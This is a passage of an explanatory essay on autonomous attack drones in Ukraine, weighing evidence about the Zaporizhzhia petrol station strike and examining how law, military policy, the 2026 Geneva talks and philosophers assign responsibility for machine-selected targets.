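McAuliffe notes in Salon that V2Us recovered in late 2025 no longer had this external communications equipment. But in February 2026 Beskrestnov showed one with a Chinese mesh modem, a radio that passes signals from drone to drone. According to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*, the modem can carry control commands. The name V2U therefore covers several versions, and a statement about how "the V2U" is controlled may not apply to all of them.

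*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. It cites the missing communications parts and drones that kept flying through jamming, selected targets independently and coordinated by visual markings, which would let a group stay together without radio. This behaviour is better evidence of autonomy than the computer alone. CSIS relied on open sources and interviews, including with Ukrainian soldiers, and TechRadar points out that Ukraine's classification of the V2U as an AI weapon lacks independent confirmation.

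If a drone had no communications parts to receive a command, nobody could have approved or stopped its attack after launch. But the missing parts don't prove that software chose the target. People could have loaded the coordinates of a particular building before launch, as they do with many cruise missiles, and used the camera and computer only to navigate to it.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

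That distinction is central to the best-known case of 2026. On the morning of 6 July, Russian drones began attacking petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia, a city close to the front. By evening, *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) reported two dead and nine injured. Ivan Fedorov, head of the regional administration, said a drone had hit the grounds of a station. A third person later died of his wounds. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

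In August, the *New York Times* reported that an autonomous drone had killed them, citing Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators who had examined wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the report. The drone flew in a group of about six Molniyas, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones that investigators examined had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas to receive an operator's commands. One computer was unencrypted, so experts could view its code and stored images of the terrain. They said the code showed what kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack.

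The experts believe that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that its software then chose a target there, probably propane tanks. The drone did not reach its target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that it failed to get around a nearby building, and Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* says that it hit the building's wall and exploded.

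Other accounts of the same report gave the machine a larger role. Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* said that the drones chose their final target themselves, and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) wrote of deaths "without a human in the loop". These versions conflict less than they seem to, because "target" can mean either the petrol station, which people chose, or a propane tank, which software chose.

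Choosing a tank within a known site is a fairly small decision, much like that of a missile that homes in on one part of a ship selected by the crew that fired it. The drone would have made a far larger decision if operators had sent it to Zaporizhzhia and left it to find any petrol station. Цензор.НЕТ reports that the computers had learned to recognise petrol stations, so they might have been able to do this, but in all the more detailed accounts, people picked the station.

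Gwara Media (2026) reports that Russia used V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. Фокус's *Прозоре та хитається від вітру* describes eight strikes on stations there within two days, and quotes an expert's estimate in early July that Russia had knocked out 200 of Ukraine's 5,000 stations in a month. Humans, rather than software, chose to target petrol stations. One station hung plastic curtains around its forecourt to stop piloted FPV drones, both radio-controlled and fibre-optic, so a pilot with a live picture and a working link would not necessarily have spared the people at the pumps.

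Even so, the missing link mattered because, if the Ukrainian account is right, nobody could divert the drone or see who was at the station when it arrived. In that case, no human was in the loop for the final choice. But people had made the more important choice beforehand, and they could have expected staff and drivers to be at a city petrol station in the morning.

The three deaths and the attacks on petrol stations are well established. The presence of Jetson Orin computers in other Russian drones is also well established, because reporters saw two of them and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed device was its product. The claim that people picked the station while software picked the tank is plausible and more specific than a guess based on missing antennas, but it relies on Ukrainian experts' reading of the code and images, which outside researchers have not publicly checked.

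The connection between that evidence and the drone that killed three people is the least certain part. Meduza notes that the *Times* article does not show that drone's wreckage. Meduza describes the readable computer as coming from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider's account suggests that the computers came from other drones. Because the drone hit a wall, the point of impact doesn't show what its target was. A drone following a fixed route that failed to clear the building could have left the same damage.

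Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings were confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Whether it would be the first is also uncertain because, according to the CSIS study of Russian drones, Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties.

### What wreckage can reveal

Investigators usually start with the parts that survive, and most parts are compatible with more than one kind of control.

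| What investigators find | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, modem or fibre on an intact drone | Nobody could steer or stop it after launch | Whether people or software chose the target |
| A modem | The drone could exchange signals | Whether anyone used it to approve attacks, watch or relay data |
| A camera and a powerful computer | The drone could process images | Whether it used them to navigate, track or select |
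| Stored pictures of terrain | It could find its way without satellites | How it would choose what to hit |
| Software trained on types of object | It could recognise such objects | Whether that function was switched on in a particular attack |

The first row applies only to an intact drone, because an explosion can destroy an antenna. Even when a drone is intact, experts may not be able to tell what a component does. In February 2026, Beskrestnov found an unfamiliar computer between a Molniya's camera and its mesh modem. He recognised it as an AI module for identifying targets but did not yet know what it did in the drone, according to Lenta.ru's *В Минобороны Украины описали новую разработку России словами «противник прогрессирует»* (2026). It could have been selecting targets, or drawing boxes on the video for a pilot connected through the modem.

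Euromaidan Press reports that one captured Molniya had a separate circuit that would blow it up if anyone opened the top cover. The drones that investigators examine are also an unrepresentative sample. Drones that work properly destroy themselves on impact, so investigators mostly see those that crashed, failed to explode or were intercepted. If a faulty early version crashes more often than a later one, the early version will be overrepresented.

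### Numbers and the people who supply them

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using AI drones at scale. McAuliffe, writing after the Zaporizhzhia strike, found no reliable estimate of their numbers but judged that they made up a small percentage of the millions of drones both sides had used. The more precise figures come from people who stand to benefit from them.

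| Figure | Who gave it | Why to be careful |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 AI-equipped Molniyas launched a day near Zaporizhzhia | A statement from General Cherry, reported in summer 2026 | The company makes interceptors that shoot them down |
| 30,000 Molniyas shot down a month | Beskrestnov, in July 2026 | He advises the government, and the figure seems to cover every version |
| Dozens of attacks a day near Zaporizhzhia by Molniyas with such technology | Beskrestnov, in October 2026 | "Such technology" may include drones that only navigate by camera |

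The first two figures differ by a factor of about 100, since 10 launches a day is 300 a month. Both could be right if the figure of 10 covers only the AI version and nearly all Molniyas still have pilots. Interfax-Ukraine's *У компанії "Генерал Черешня" заявили про перші успішні ураження російського безпілотника "Молнія"* gives that figure for the AI version, but Euromaidan Press gives it for Molniyas in general.

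Manufacturers can also make a success rate look better by choosing what to count. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones with terminal guidance. Jamming, bad weather and faults stop 50 before the pilot can lock on to a target, and 40 of the other 50 hit something. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a hit rate of 80%, although only 40% of the launched drones hit anything. Neither figure shows how many of the 40 hit what the pilot had chosen, or how many pilots would have called off the attack if they had still had a link to the drone.

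Many news stories can also rest on very little independent evidence. NV, Gwara Media, Lenta.ru and Новини.LIVE all rely on Beskrestnov for what they report about Russian AI drones, and so does Militarnyi's story about the V2U's mesh modem. He is a valuable source because he examines captured equipment and has often been specific about what he doesn't know. But five stories based on his judgement provide little more evidence than one, just as several crew members repeating the same altitude added little on the *Vincennes*.

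His own description also became firmer over time. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reported on 3 July that Russia was using the autonomous Molniya in large numbers, but recalled an earlier post in which he had described full autonomy as a near-future prospect. Four days later he said on the radio that the drones could already find and attack their targets. He may have examined more wreckage in between. Ukrainian officials also have reasons to stress the danger, since doing so may persuade allies to send interceptors and tighten controls on computer chips.

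Claims about Ukraine's autonomous drones have the same weakness. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. McAuliffe notes that reports of preprogramming make it unclear whether the drones chose their own targets.

After leaving office, Mykhailo Fedorov said that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, and that it had attacked fuel stores and military equipment without killing any civilians. According to McAuliffe, Fedorov described a drone with no radio connection to a pilot. Such a drone can't send back pictures of the people near its target, so his claim about civilians must rest on another source, such as a second drone overhead or reports from the ground.

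## What law and military policy say about who answers for an attack

The law of armed conflict binds people in the same way whether they fire a rifle or supervise a drone. But states wrote most of it assuming that a person chooses each target, so blame is harder to assign when software chooses.

Suppose a drone watches a village road and its software marks a lorry as a military truck. The lorry belongs to a farm, and six workers are sitting in the open back, where anyone who looked carefully at the video would see them. The drone dives and kills all six.

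In one version, the operator glances at the picture for two seconds and approves the attack. In the other, the software selects the lorry and the drone dives ten seconds later unless the operator cancels, but the operator is looking at another drone's picture and does nothing. With the delays in the earlier ten-second example, the operator has seven seconds to stop the attack.

### The duty to take precautions

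The main rules on choosing targets are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977). Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not attack if they expect that harm to be excessive relative to the military gain. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, they must call off the attack. Another article requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States has not joined the protocol, but it accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions.

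An honest mistake does not necessarily break these rules. The test is whether the attackers did what was practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. An operator who approves an attack after two seconds, when nothing prevented a longer look, has probably failed that test. The case against the operator would be weaker if the lorry had seemed about to fire on friendly troops.

In the supervised version, it is less clear who decided on the attack. The operator did not choose the lorry, and software cannot owe a legal duty. The most likely candidates are the commander who sent the drone to that road and the staff who set its limits. An investigator could ask them why they allowed only ten seconds, how many drones the operator had to watch, and whether they could have made the drone wait for approval.

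Another problem is that Article 57 requires an attack to be called off when a mistake becomes apparent, but does not specify to whom. If a person must actually notice the workers, an operator who was looking elsewhere had no duty to cancel. A force could then lighten its duties by giving each operator more drones to watch. It makes more sense to read this rule together with the same article's general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. The force would then have to organise supervision so that somebody had a fair chance of noticing the workers.

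### What the operator has to know

Failing to take precautions is not automatically a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must mean to cause it or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

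An operator who recognised the six people as farm workers and approved the attack anyway could be guilty of a war crime. An operator who sincerely believed the lorry was a military truck lacks the intent required for that crime, even if the belief was careless.

The difficult case is an operator who suspects the people targeted are civilians and chooses not to zoom in. In the *Galić* case (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. In the *Bemba* case (2009), the International Criminal Court read Article 30 of its statute as requiring more than recklessness, so the same operator might be guilty before one court and not the other. National military law can go further, and US forces, for example, can prosecute a negligent failure to perform a duty. But they decide for themselves whether to bring charges, and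 the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes led to administrative penalties or no penalties at all.

A prosecutor would have to prove more against the supervisor. Doing nothing is normally a crime only when the law imposes a duty to act, so the supervisor's role must have included stopping bad attacks. The supervisor must also have seen the workers and understood who they were, and a cancel command must have been able to reach the drone in time. If the workers had stayed hidden under a tarpaulin until two seconds before the dive, the delayed video would have shown them only as the drone dived.

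A missing cancel command is also weaker evidence than an approval, which leaves a record that somebody pressed a button at a known time. The operator may have wanted the workers dead, mistaken them for soldiers or been looking at another screen. To tell which, a prosecutor would need to know what the screens showed, what else demanded the operator's attention and perhaps where the operator was looking.

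If the operator also launched the drone, a prosecutor can point to the launch as an act, but nobody knew at that moment which vehicle the software would choose. Suppose tests show that 2% of missions end in an attack on a civilian vehicle. An operator who launches one mission has little reason to think that it will kill civilians, while a commander who orders 200 such missions can be about 98% sure that at least one will hit a civilian vehicle. Lawyers could dispute whether this counts as knowledge about any particular attack, but the commander can see the risk more clearly than the operator.

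### When a commander answers for a subordinate

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It is easier for a prosecutor to prove that a commander should have known than to prove the intent that the operator's own crime requires.

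The subordinate must still have committed a crime. If the approving operator made an honest mistake, or the supervisor simply failed to notice the workers, the commander is not liable under Article 28. A software fault does not make the commander liable under Article 28 either, because a machine is not a subordinate who can commit a crime.

A commander can also be guilty because of their own decisions. If several reports show that the drone mistakes farm lorries for military trucks, and the commander keeps sending it to farm roads, a prosecutor can rely on what the commander knew. That argument is stronger for a series of strikes than for the first one, when the commander may have had no warning.

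### The state and its weapons

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. A claimant doesn't have to identify a guilty soldier, or prove intent unless the rule in question requires it. Proof that the operator or the mission planners failed to take feasible precautions would be enough. Whether the operator approves each attack or only supervises the system therefore matters much less in a claim against the state than in a criminal trial.

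Claims against a state over an attack are hard to enforce. State immunity often blocks victims from suing in foreign courts, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The attacking force also usually holds the recordings. Iran brought a case to the International Court of Justice over Iran Air 655, but the two states settled in 1996, before the court ruled on who was at fault. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims without accepting legal liability.

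Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to examine, before a new weapon reaches the battlefield, whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. Reviewers of the drone in the example should ask how often its software confuses farm lorries with military trucks, and how often operators catch the error. For the supervised version, they should also ask for tests in which an operator watches several drones and has ten seconds to react. Article 36 sets no penalty for reviewers who miss a fault, but a written warning from them could later help to prove that a commander knew of the danger.

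The United States reviews weapons under its own rules and is trying to do so faster. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes instructions, signed by defence secretary Pete Hegseth on 28 September 2026, that call for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of the reviewers receiving the necessary information. Ten days may be plenty for a simple jammer, but to assess software that makes a serious mistake once in several hundred attacks, reviewers would depend almost entirely on testing that others had finished before the review began.

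The two versions of the lorry strike compare as follows:

| Route | What somebody must prove | Operator who approved | Supervisor who did not cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions | The attackers failed to do what was feasible | The two-second look is strong evidence | The evidence concerns staffing, time limits and the choice of mode |
| Operator's crime | A criminal act or omission, with intent and knowledge | The button press proves the act, but not the knowledge | The duty to act, the knowledge and the chance to cancel are all open to dispute |
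| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime, which the commander knew or should have known about | Depends on proving the operator's intent | Harder, because the subordinate's crime is harder to prove |
| State responsibility | The state's forces broke an international rule | A failure of precaution is enough | Much the same |
| Weapons review | The state failed to examine the weapon properly | Needs tests of the display and the approval step | Also needs tests of whether a busy supervisor can intervene |

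### What US policy requires

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each attack. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and US diplomats have defended this flexibility by arguing that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even between different functions of the same weapon.

The US Department of Defense also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. This covers both the commander who sent the drone to the village road and the operator who failed to cancel, but it doesn't settle how to divide blame between them.

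The supervised version of the drone would need senior approval, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover attacks on objects to defend bases, crewed platforms and deployed drones, not a search for lorries. Under the directive, a drone that can switch between waiting for an operator's approval and attacking by itself also needs senior approval, even if the army promises never to let it attack by itself. So does an existing weapon modified to be autonomous. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

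Official statements often make the policy sound stricter than it is. A Pentagon official quoted by NDTV said that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI did not autonomously select or strike targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a similar statement attributing such a requirement to Directive 3000.09, which contains none. The officials may be describing current practice, but the department could change that practice without violating the directive. Its revised targeting doctrine already says future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

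According to the statement in NOTUS, responsibility for lawful use "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", not with the software. In the lorry example, though, the operator could blame the commander for assigning too many drones, and the commander could blame the operator, who had seven seconds to press a button.

The department's own projects also follow its guidance unevenly. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten AI projects, including ones that identify targets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office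 that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable overall rate, and some were at an early stage. Still, a force that does not monitor a weapon may never collect evidence that its software confuses farm lorries with military ones.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the department to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending when Just Security published its analysis on 24 July. In late November, the January 2023 text was still the latest version known to be public. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished an update that it has not released.

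The memorandum, which gives some idea of what the update might contain, calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This could describe an operator who cancels the attack on the lorry or a technician who corrects the software the next day, after the six workers have died. To protect anyone on the road, a new directive would have to specify when people must be able to intervene.

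Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum's passage on accountability makes commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but it does not mention civilians killed in attacks abroad, so it is narrower than that summary suggests. The memorandum also gives nobody a right to sue. The farm workers' families would gain nothing from it directly, although it would not affect any claim they had under other law.

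### The Senate's proposal

A policy gives less protection than a statute because an administration can rewrite it. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee put the directive's standard into its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. The draft would also write the existing senior review into law.

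The committee defines the standard in more detail than the directive does. Weapons would have to allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or end an attack. They would also need a fail-safe for manual control, enough monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The department would have to keep a record of failures and near misses. In the lorry case, these records could show why the software chose the vehicle and whether earlier missions had produced the same mistake. They would be less useful for proving what the operator noticed, unless they also showed what was on the operator's screen.

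The requirement to allow intervention would also be hard to apply to a drone without a radio link, such as those that Russia reportedly used in Zaporizhzhia. Lawyers might argue that a timer which ends the mission satisfies it, although a timer cannot call off a strike because there are six people in the back of a lorry. The bill does not oppose autonomous weapons in general, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill's only categorical ban in this area concerns decisions to launch or detonate nuclear weapons.

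The House committee's version tells the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but leaves the details to the department. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a common bill. In Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected the bill to be settled at the same time as defence spending. If Congress doesn't finish before the new members take office in January, the bill will lapse and the new Congress, with Democrats in control of both chambers, will have to start again.

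### British and French policy

Britain also has no general rule that a person must approve each attack. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences against hypersonic missiles may have to fire faster than a person can react. It also requires clear human responsibility for AI systems from design to use.

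The British government says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but it has declined to adopt an official definition of them, which makes the promise hard to test. A drone that hunts for lorries without a radio link could be called fully autonomous in ordinary speech, but could still count as having "human involvement" because an officer set its search area.

In an opinion published in 2021, the French armed forces ministry's ethics committee opposed fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defined as systems that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without any assessment of the situation by the military command. It accepted that a commander could delegate the identification and attack of targets to a weapon, provided the commander had assessed the situation and set limits of time, place and conditions.

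The French definition is clearer, but it excludes very little that armies use today. The software in the lorry strike applied its existing rules, without rewriting them, and produced a wrong result. Both the approved and the supervised attack could therefore be permitted under the French definition, and probably under British policy. The French committee makes it easier to identify who should answer questions afterwards, because some commander must have assessed the road before the drone arrived. Under British policy, the question is whether ten seconds of supervision suited a village road, which leaves more room for argument.

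### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Countries have tried to turn these national standards into a common rule through talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal. At the previous review conference, in 2021, most countries wanted to negotiate binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing such negotiations. The United States instead proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which got little support.

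The talks produced some shared language on human control. In 2019, governments endorsed the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. By 2025, the draft text from the convention's group of government experts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term treaty supporters want, and "context-appropriate" matches the British formula. A government could accept this wording and still believe that a ten-second veto was enough.

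The latest review conference ended in Geneva in the early hours of 21 November 2026, after five days of talks. States agreed to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. Yeni Şafak reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, uses "elaborate", which may be another translation of the same French verb. Neither word commits states to writing a treaty. According to A News, the experts may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol.

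The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Israel did too, and that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how to keep weapons under human control. Under that approach, the law would treat the two versions of the lorry strike as it does now, with the same difficulties of proof.

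Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty soon. In October, according to the Red Cross, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. The General Assembly decides by vote, so the opponents could not block the text there, although they could do so in Geneva.

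The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The restrictions it has proposed since 2021 include limits on where an attack happens and how long it lasts, effective human supervision, and use only where no civilians are present. The ban on targeting people would probably not cover the lorry drone, because its software looks for vehicles. But a rule that kept such drones away from civilians would have kept it off the village road, regardless of how quickly its operator could react. Such a rule would also make it easier to assign blame, because an investigator could ask who sent the drone to a village and would not have to work out what the operator saw.

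Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines and cluster munitions. This would avoid the consensus rule but might leave out the countries that matter most, since neither the United States nor Russia joined either of those treaties. A protocol inside the convention could bind more of the major drone makers, if they agreed to it. It could also require states to punish individuals, as the convention's 1996 protocol on mines already does for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules. The same provision would cover an operator who saw the farm workers and let the drone continue, but not one who was watching another screen, because "wilfully" excludes mere inattention.

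## Arguments about whether an operator can fairly be held responsible

A court has to decide what a prosecutor can prove against an operator, while philosophers ask whether it would be fair to blame the operator even if everyone knew exactly what the operator saw, thought and did.

The supervised version of the earlier lorry strike illustrates most of the disagreement. It has the same ten-second window and seven seconds in which to cancel. This time the supervisor is paying attention, but the picture is so blurred that the six farm workers in the back could be sacks of grain. The supervisor is still trying to tell what is in the lorry when the time runs out, and all six workers are killed.

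### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually place two conditions on responsibility. The person must have known what they were doing, or been at fault for not knowing, and they must have had control over what happened.

Suppose first that the drone had needed an operator's approval to attack, and that the operator had the same picture and the same seven seconds. This operator has plenty of control, because the lorry drives on if they do nothing. They know very little about the target, but they know that the picture is too poor to judge. Ignorance is therefore a weak excuse for approving the attack, since they could have waited. It is a better excuse if the software displayed a label that made the identification look more certain than the picture justified.

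The supervisor knows just as little, but the attack goes ahead while they hesitate. They could have cancelled to be safe, but whether they should have depends largely on their instructions. If the commander told supervisors to cancel every doubtful attack, this supervisor failed to do so. If they were told to step in only when they saw a clear mistake, the supervisor followed the instruction, and the blame shifts towards whoever wrote it. A commander who wants speed may well prefer the second instruction, because supervisors who cancel every unclear attack turn the veto back into a requirement for approval.

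The cancel button also gives the supervisor less control than it appears to. The supervisor can press it, but with seven seconds and a blurred picture, has little way of knowing when to.

People can be responsible for their own helplessness. A supervisor who arrived drunk, or switched off an alert because it was annoying, could not fairly use a lack of time or attention as an excuse. But if the camera, the ten-second limit and the number of drones on the screen made the supervisor helpless, other people chose those conditions.

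### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that sometimes nobody is responsible for what a machine does. Traditionally, the maker or operator is held responsible. But a machine that learns may come to behave in ways that neither of them could have predicted, even in principle, and Matthias concluded that neither could then be responsible. Society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not close.

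Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an aircraft whose artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. His argument runs as follows:

1. A just war requires that somebody can justly answer for the deaths in it, especially those of civilians. An army that ignores this treats its enemies like vermin and denies their relatives an explanation.
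2. The programmers do not answer for the bombing if they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it learned to act in ways they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander does not answer for it if the machine really chose its own target, because the commander's orders influenced its actions without determining them.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer. Sending a machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be as serious as sending a human soldier.
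5. Nobody can therefore justly answer for the bombing, and it is unethical to use such machines in war.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed themselves.

Sparrow expected that requiring human approval would avoid the problem only for a time, because faster combat and vulnerable radio links would push armies to drop the requirement. The jamming in Ukraine supports his point about the links, although pilots there usually still choose the target. He also noticed that the problem can arise even with a human in the loop. If software has already marked the objects on a pilot's display as friend or foe, it is unclear how far the pilot can be held responsible for a wrong mark. Both versions of the lorry strike raise this difficulty.

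The third step is the weakest when the argument is applied to the lorry. Sparrow accepted that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target, and he thought existing autonomous weapons were similar. Software that classifies vehicles by their appearance, with an error rate that testers can estimate, is closer to artillery than to a machine that bombs prisoners for reasons of its own. Matthias's version requires only that the machine be unpredictable, but unpredictability alone doesn't remove responsibility. Somebody who throws bottles from a balcony into a busy street can't predict who will be hit, but is still to blame because the danger was obvious.

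### What commanders accept when they launch

Himmelreich (2019) rejects the claim that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons do harm. Under his definition, a commander controls an outcome if it would occur in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gave a certain order, and would not occur without that order. Suppose a commander orders a drone to search a village road. The order does not guarantee that farm workers will die, but it exposes the villagers to that risk, and without it the drone would pose no danger to them. The commander therefore controls the risk, if not the particular deaths.

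Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reply that this kind of control depends on how well the commander can foresee the situation. On a crowded battlefield, people and vehicles keep moving, so the scene may differ from what the commander expected. The commander might then say that nobody could have been expected to plan for the change, such as a harvest.

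That excuse is fair for a commander who had good test results from similar roads, but poor for one who knew that all the tests were on empty ranges. The second commander resembles the operator who approves an attack on a blurred lorry, because both knew how little information they had and could have held back.

Horowitz's argument that human judgment comes before launch has the same limit. It identifies people who can answer for a launch, but it doesn't show that they had enough information to launch responsibly.

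Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the case of child soldiers to argue against a responsibility gap. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and armed them. Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his lieutenants responsible for the children's killings because the children were not competent to carry weapons. By the same reasoning, a commander who gives a machine a task it cannot do adequately is negligent and therefore responsible for the killings that result.

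Simpson and Müller do accept a narrower gap, in which nobody is to *blame*. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being at fault, because the money needed for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. They call the required reliability a tolerance level. A robot might kill one civilian for every 100 combatants and nobody would be to blame, provided that regulators set the level properly, engineers built the robot to meet it and soldiers used it only in permitted conditions.

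The level of risk to civilians has to meet two conditions. The robots must put the other side's civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology can feasibly make it. Suppose a human force would kill six civilians in 1,000 attacks on a district, while drones would kill four in the same number. If the drones are so cheap that the commander orders 3,000 attacks, they will kill 12 civilians and fail the first condition, even though each attack is less dangerous. Even with only 1,000 attacks, they would fail the second condition if a better camera could feasibly have reduced the four deaths to two. The blur in the supervisor's picture may therefore be somebody's fault, though not the supervisor's.

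A single strike also cannot show whether a weapon meets its tolerance level. Simpson and Müller make this point by noting that one patient's hallucination does not show whether mefloquine, a malaria drug, causes hallucinations too often. The farm workers' families would likewise have to wait for statistics that the army holds. Even if those statistics showed that the drone was within its permitted error rate, that would hardly be the explanation that Sparrow thought relatives were owed.

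### Taking responsibility in advance

Somebody could also agree beforehand to answer for whatever the drone does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. They agree with Sparrow that someone must answer for every action in a war, but argue that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility for the machines. For the lorry strike, that might be a general who accepted it before the campaign began.

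If the general who signed off on a drone were held responsible for its wrongful strikes, the victims' families would know whom to ask for an explanation, and the general would have a strong reason to examine the drone before signing. A general who expected to lose their career over a wrongful strike might insist that operators get more time to decide or a clearer image of the target.

A promise to accept responsibility may not make blame fair. An insurer can agree to pay for a fire without being to blame for it. If the general had no way of learning about the fault in the software, punishing them would satisfy the agreement without punishing a wrongdoer. The promise may also have few consequences for the person who makes it. After the Kabul strike, General McKenzie publicly accepted responsibility, and nobody was punished.

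The "high standing" condition matters because a junior supervisor who signs the same promise may have had no real choice. An army could use such a signed promise to shift blame to the person least able to change the weapon.

### Moral crumple zones

When an automated system fails, people may blame someone who had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern, based on a study of several well-known accidents and their press coverage. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, says that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

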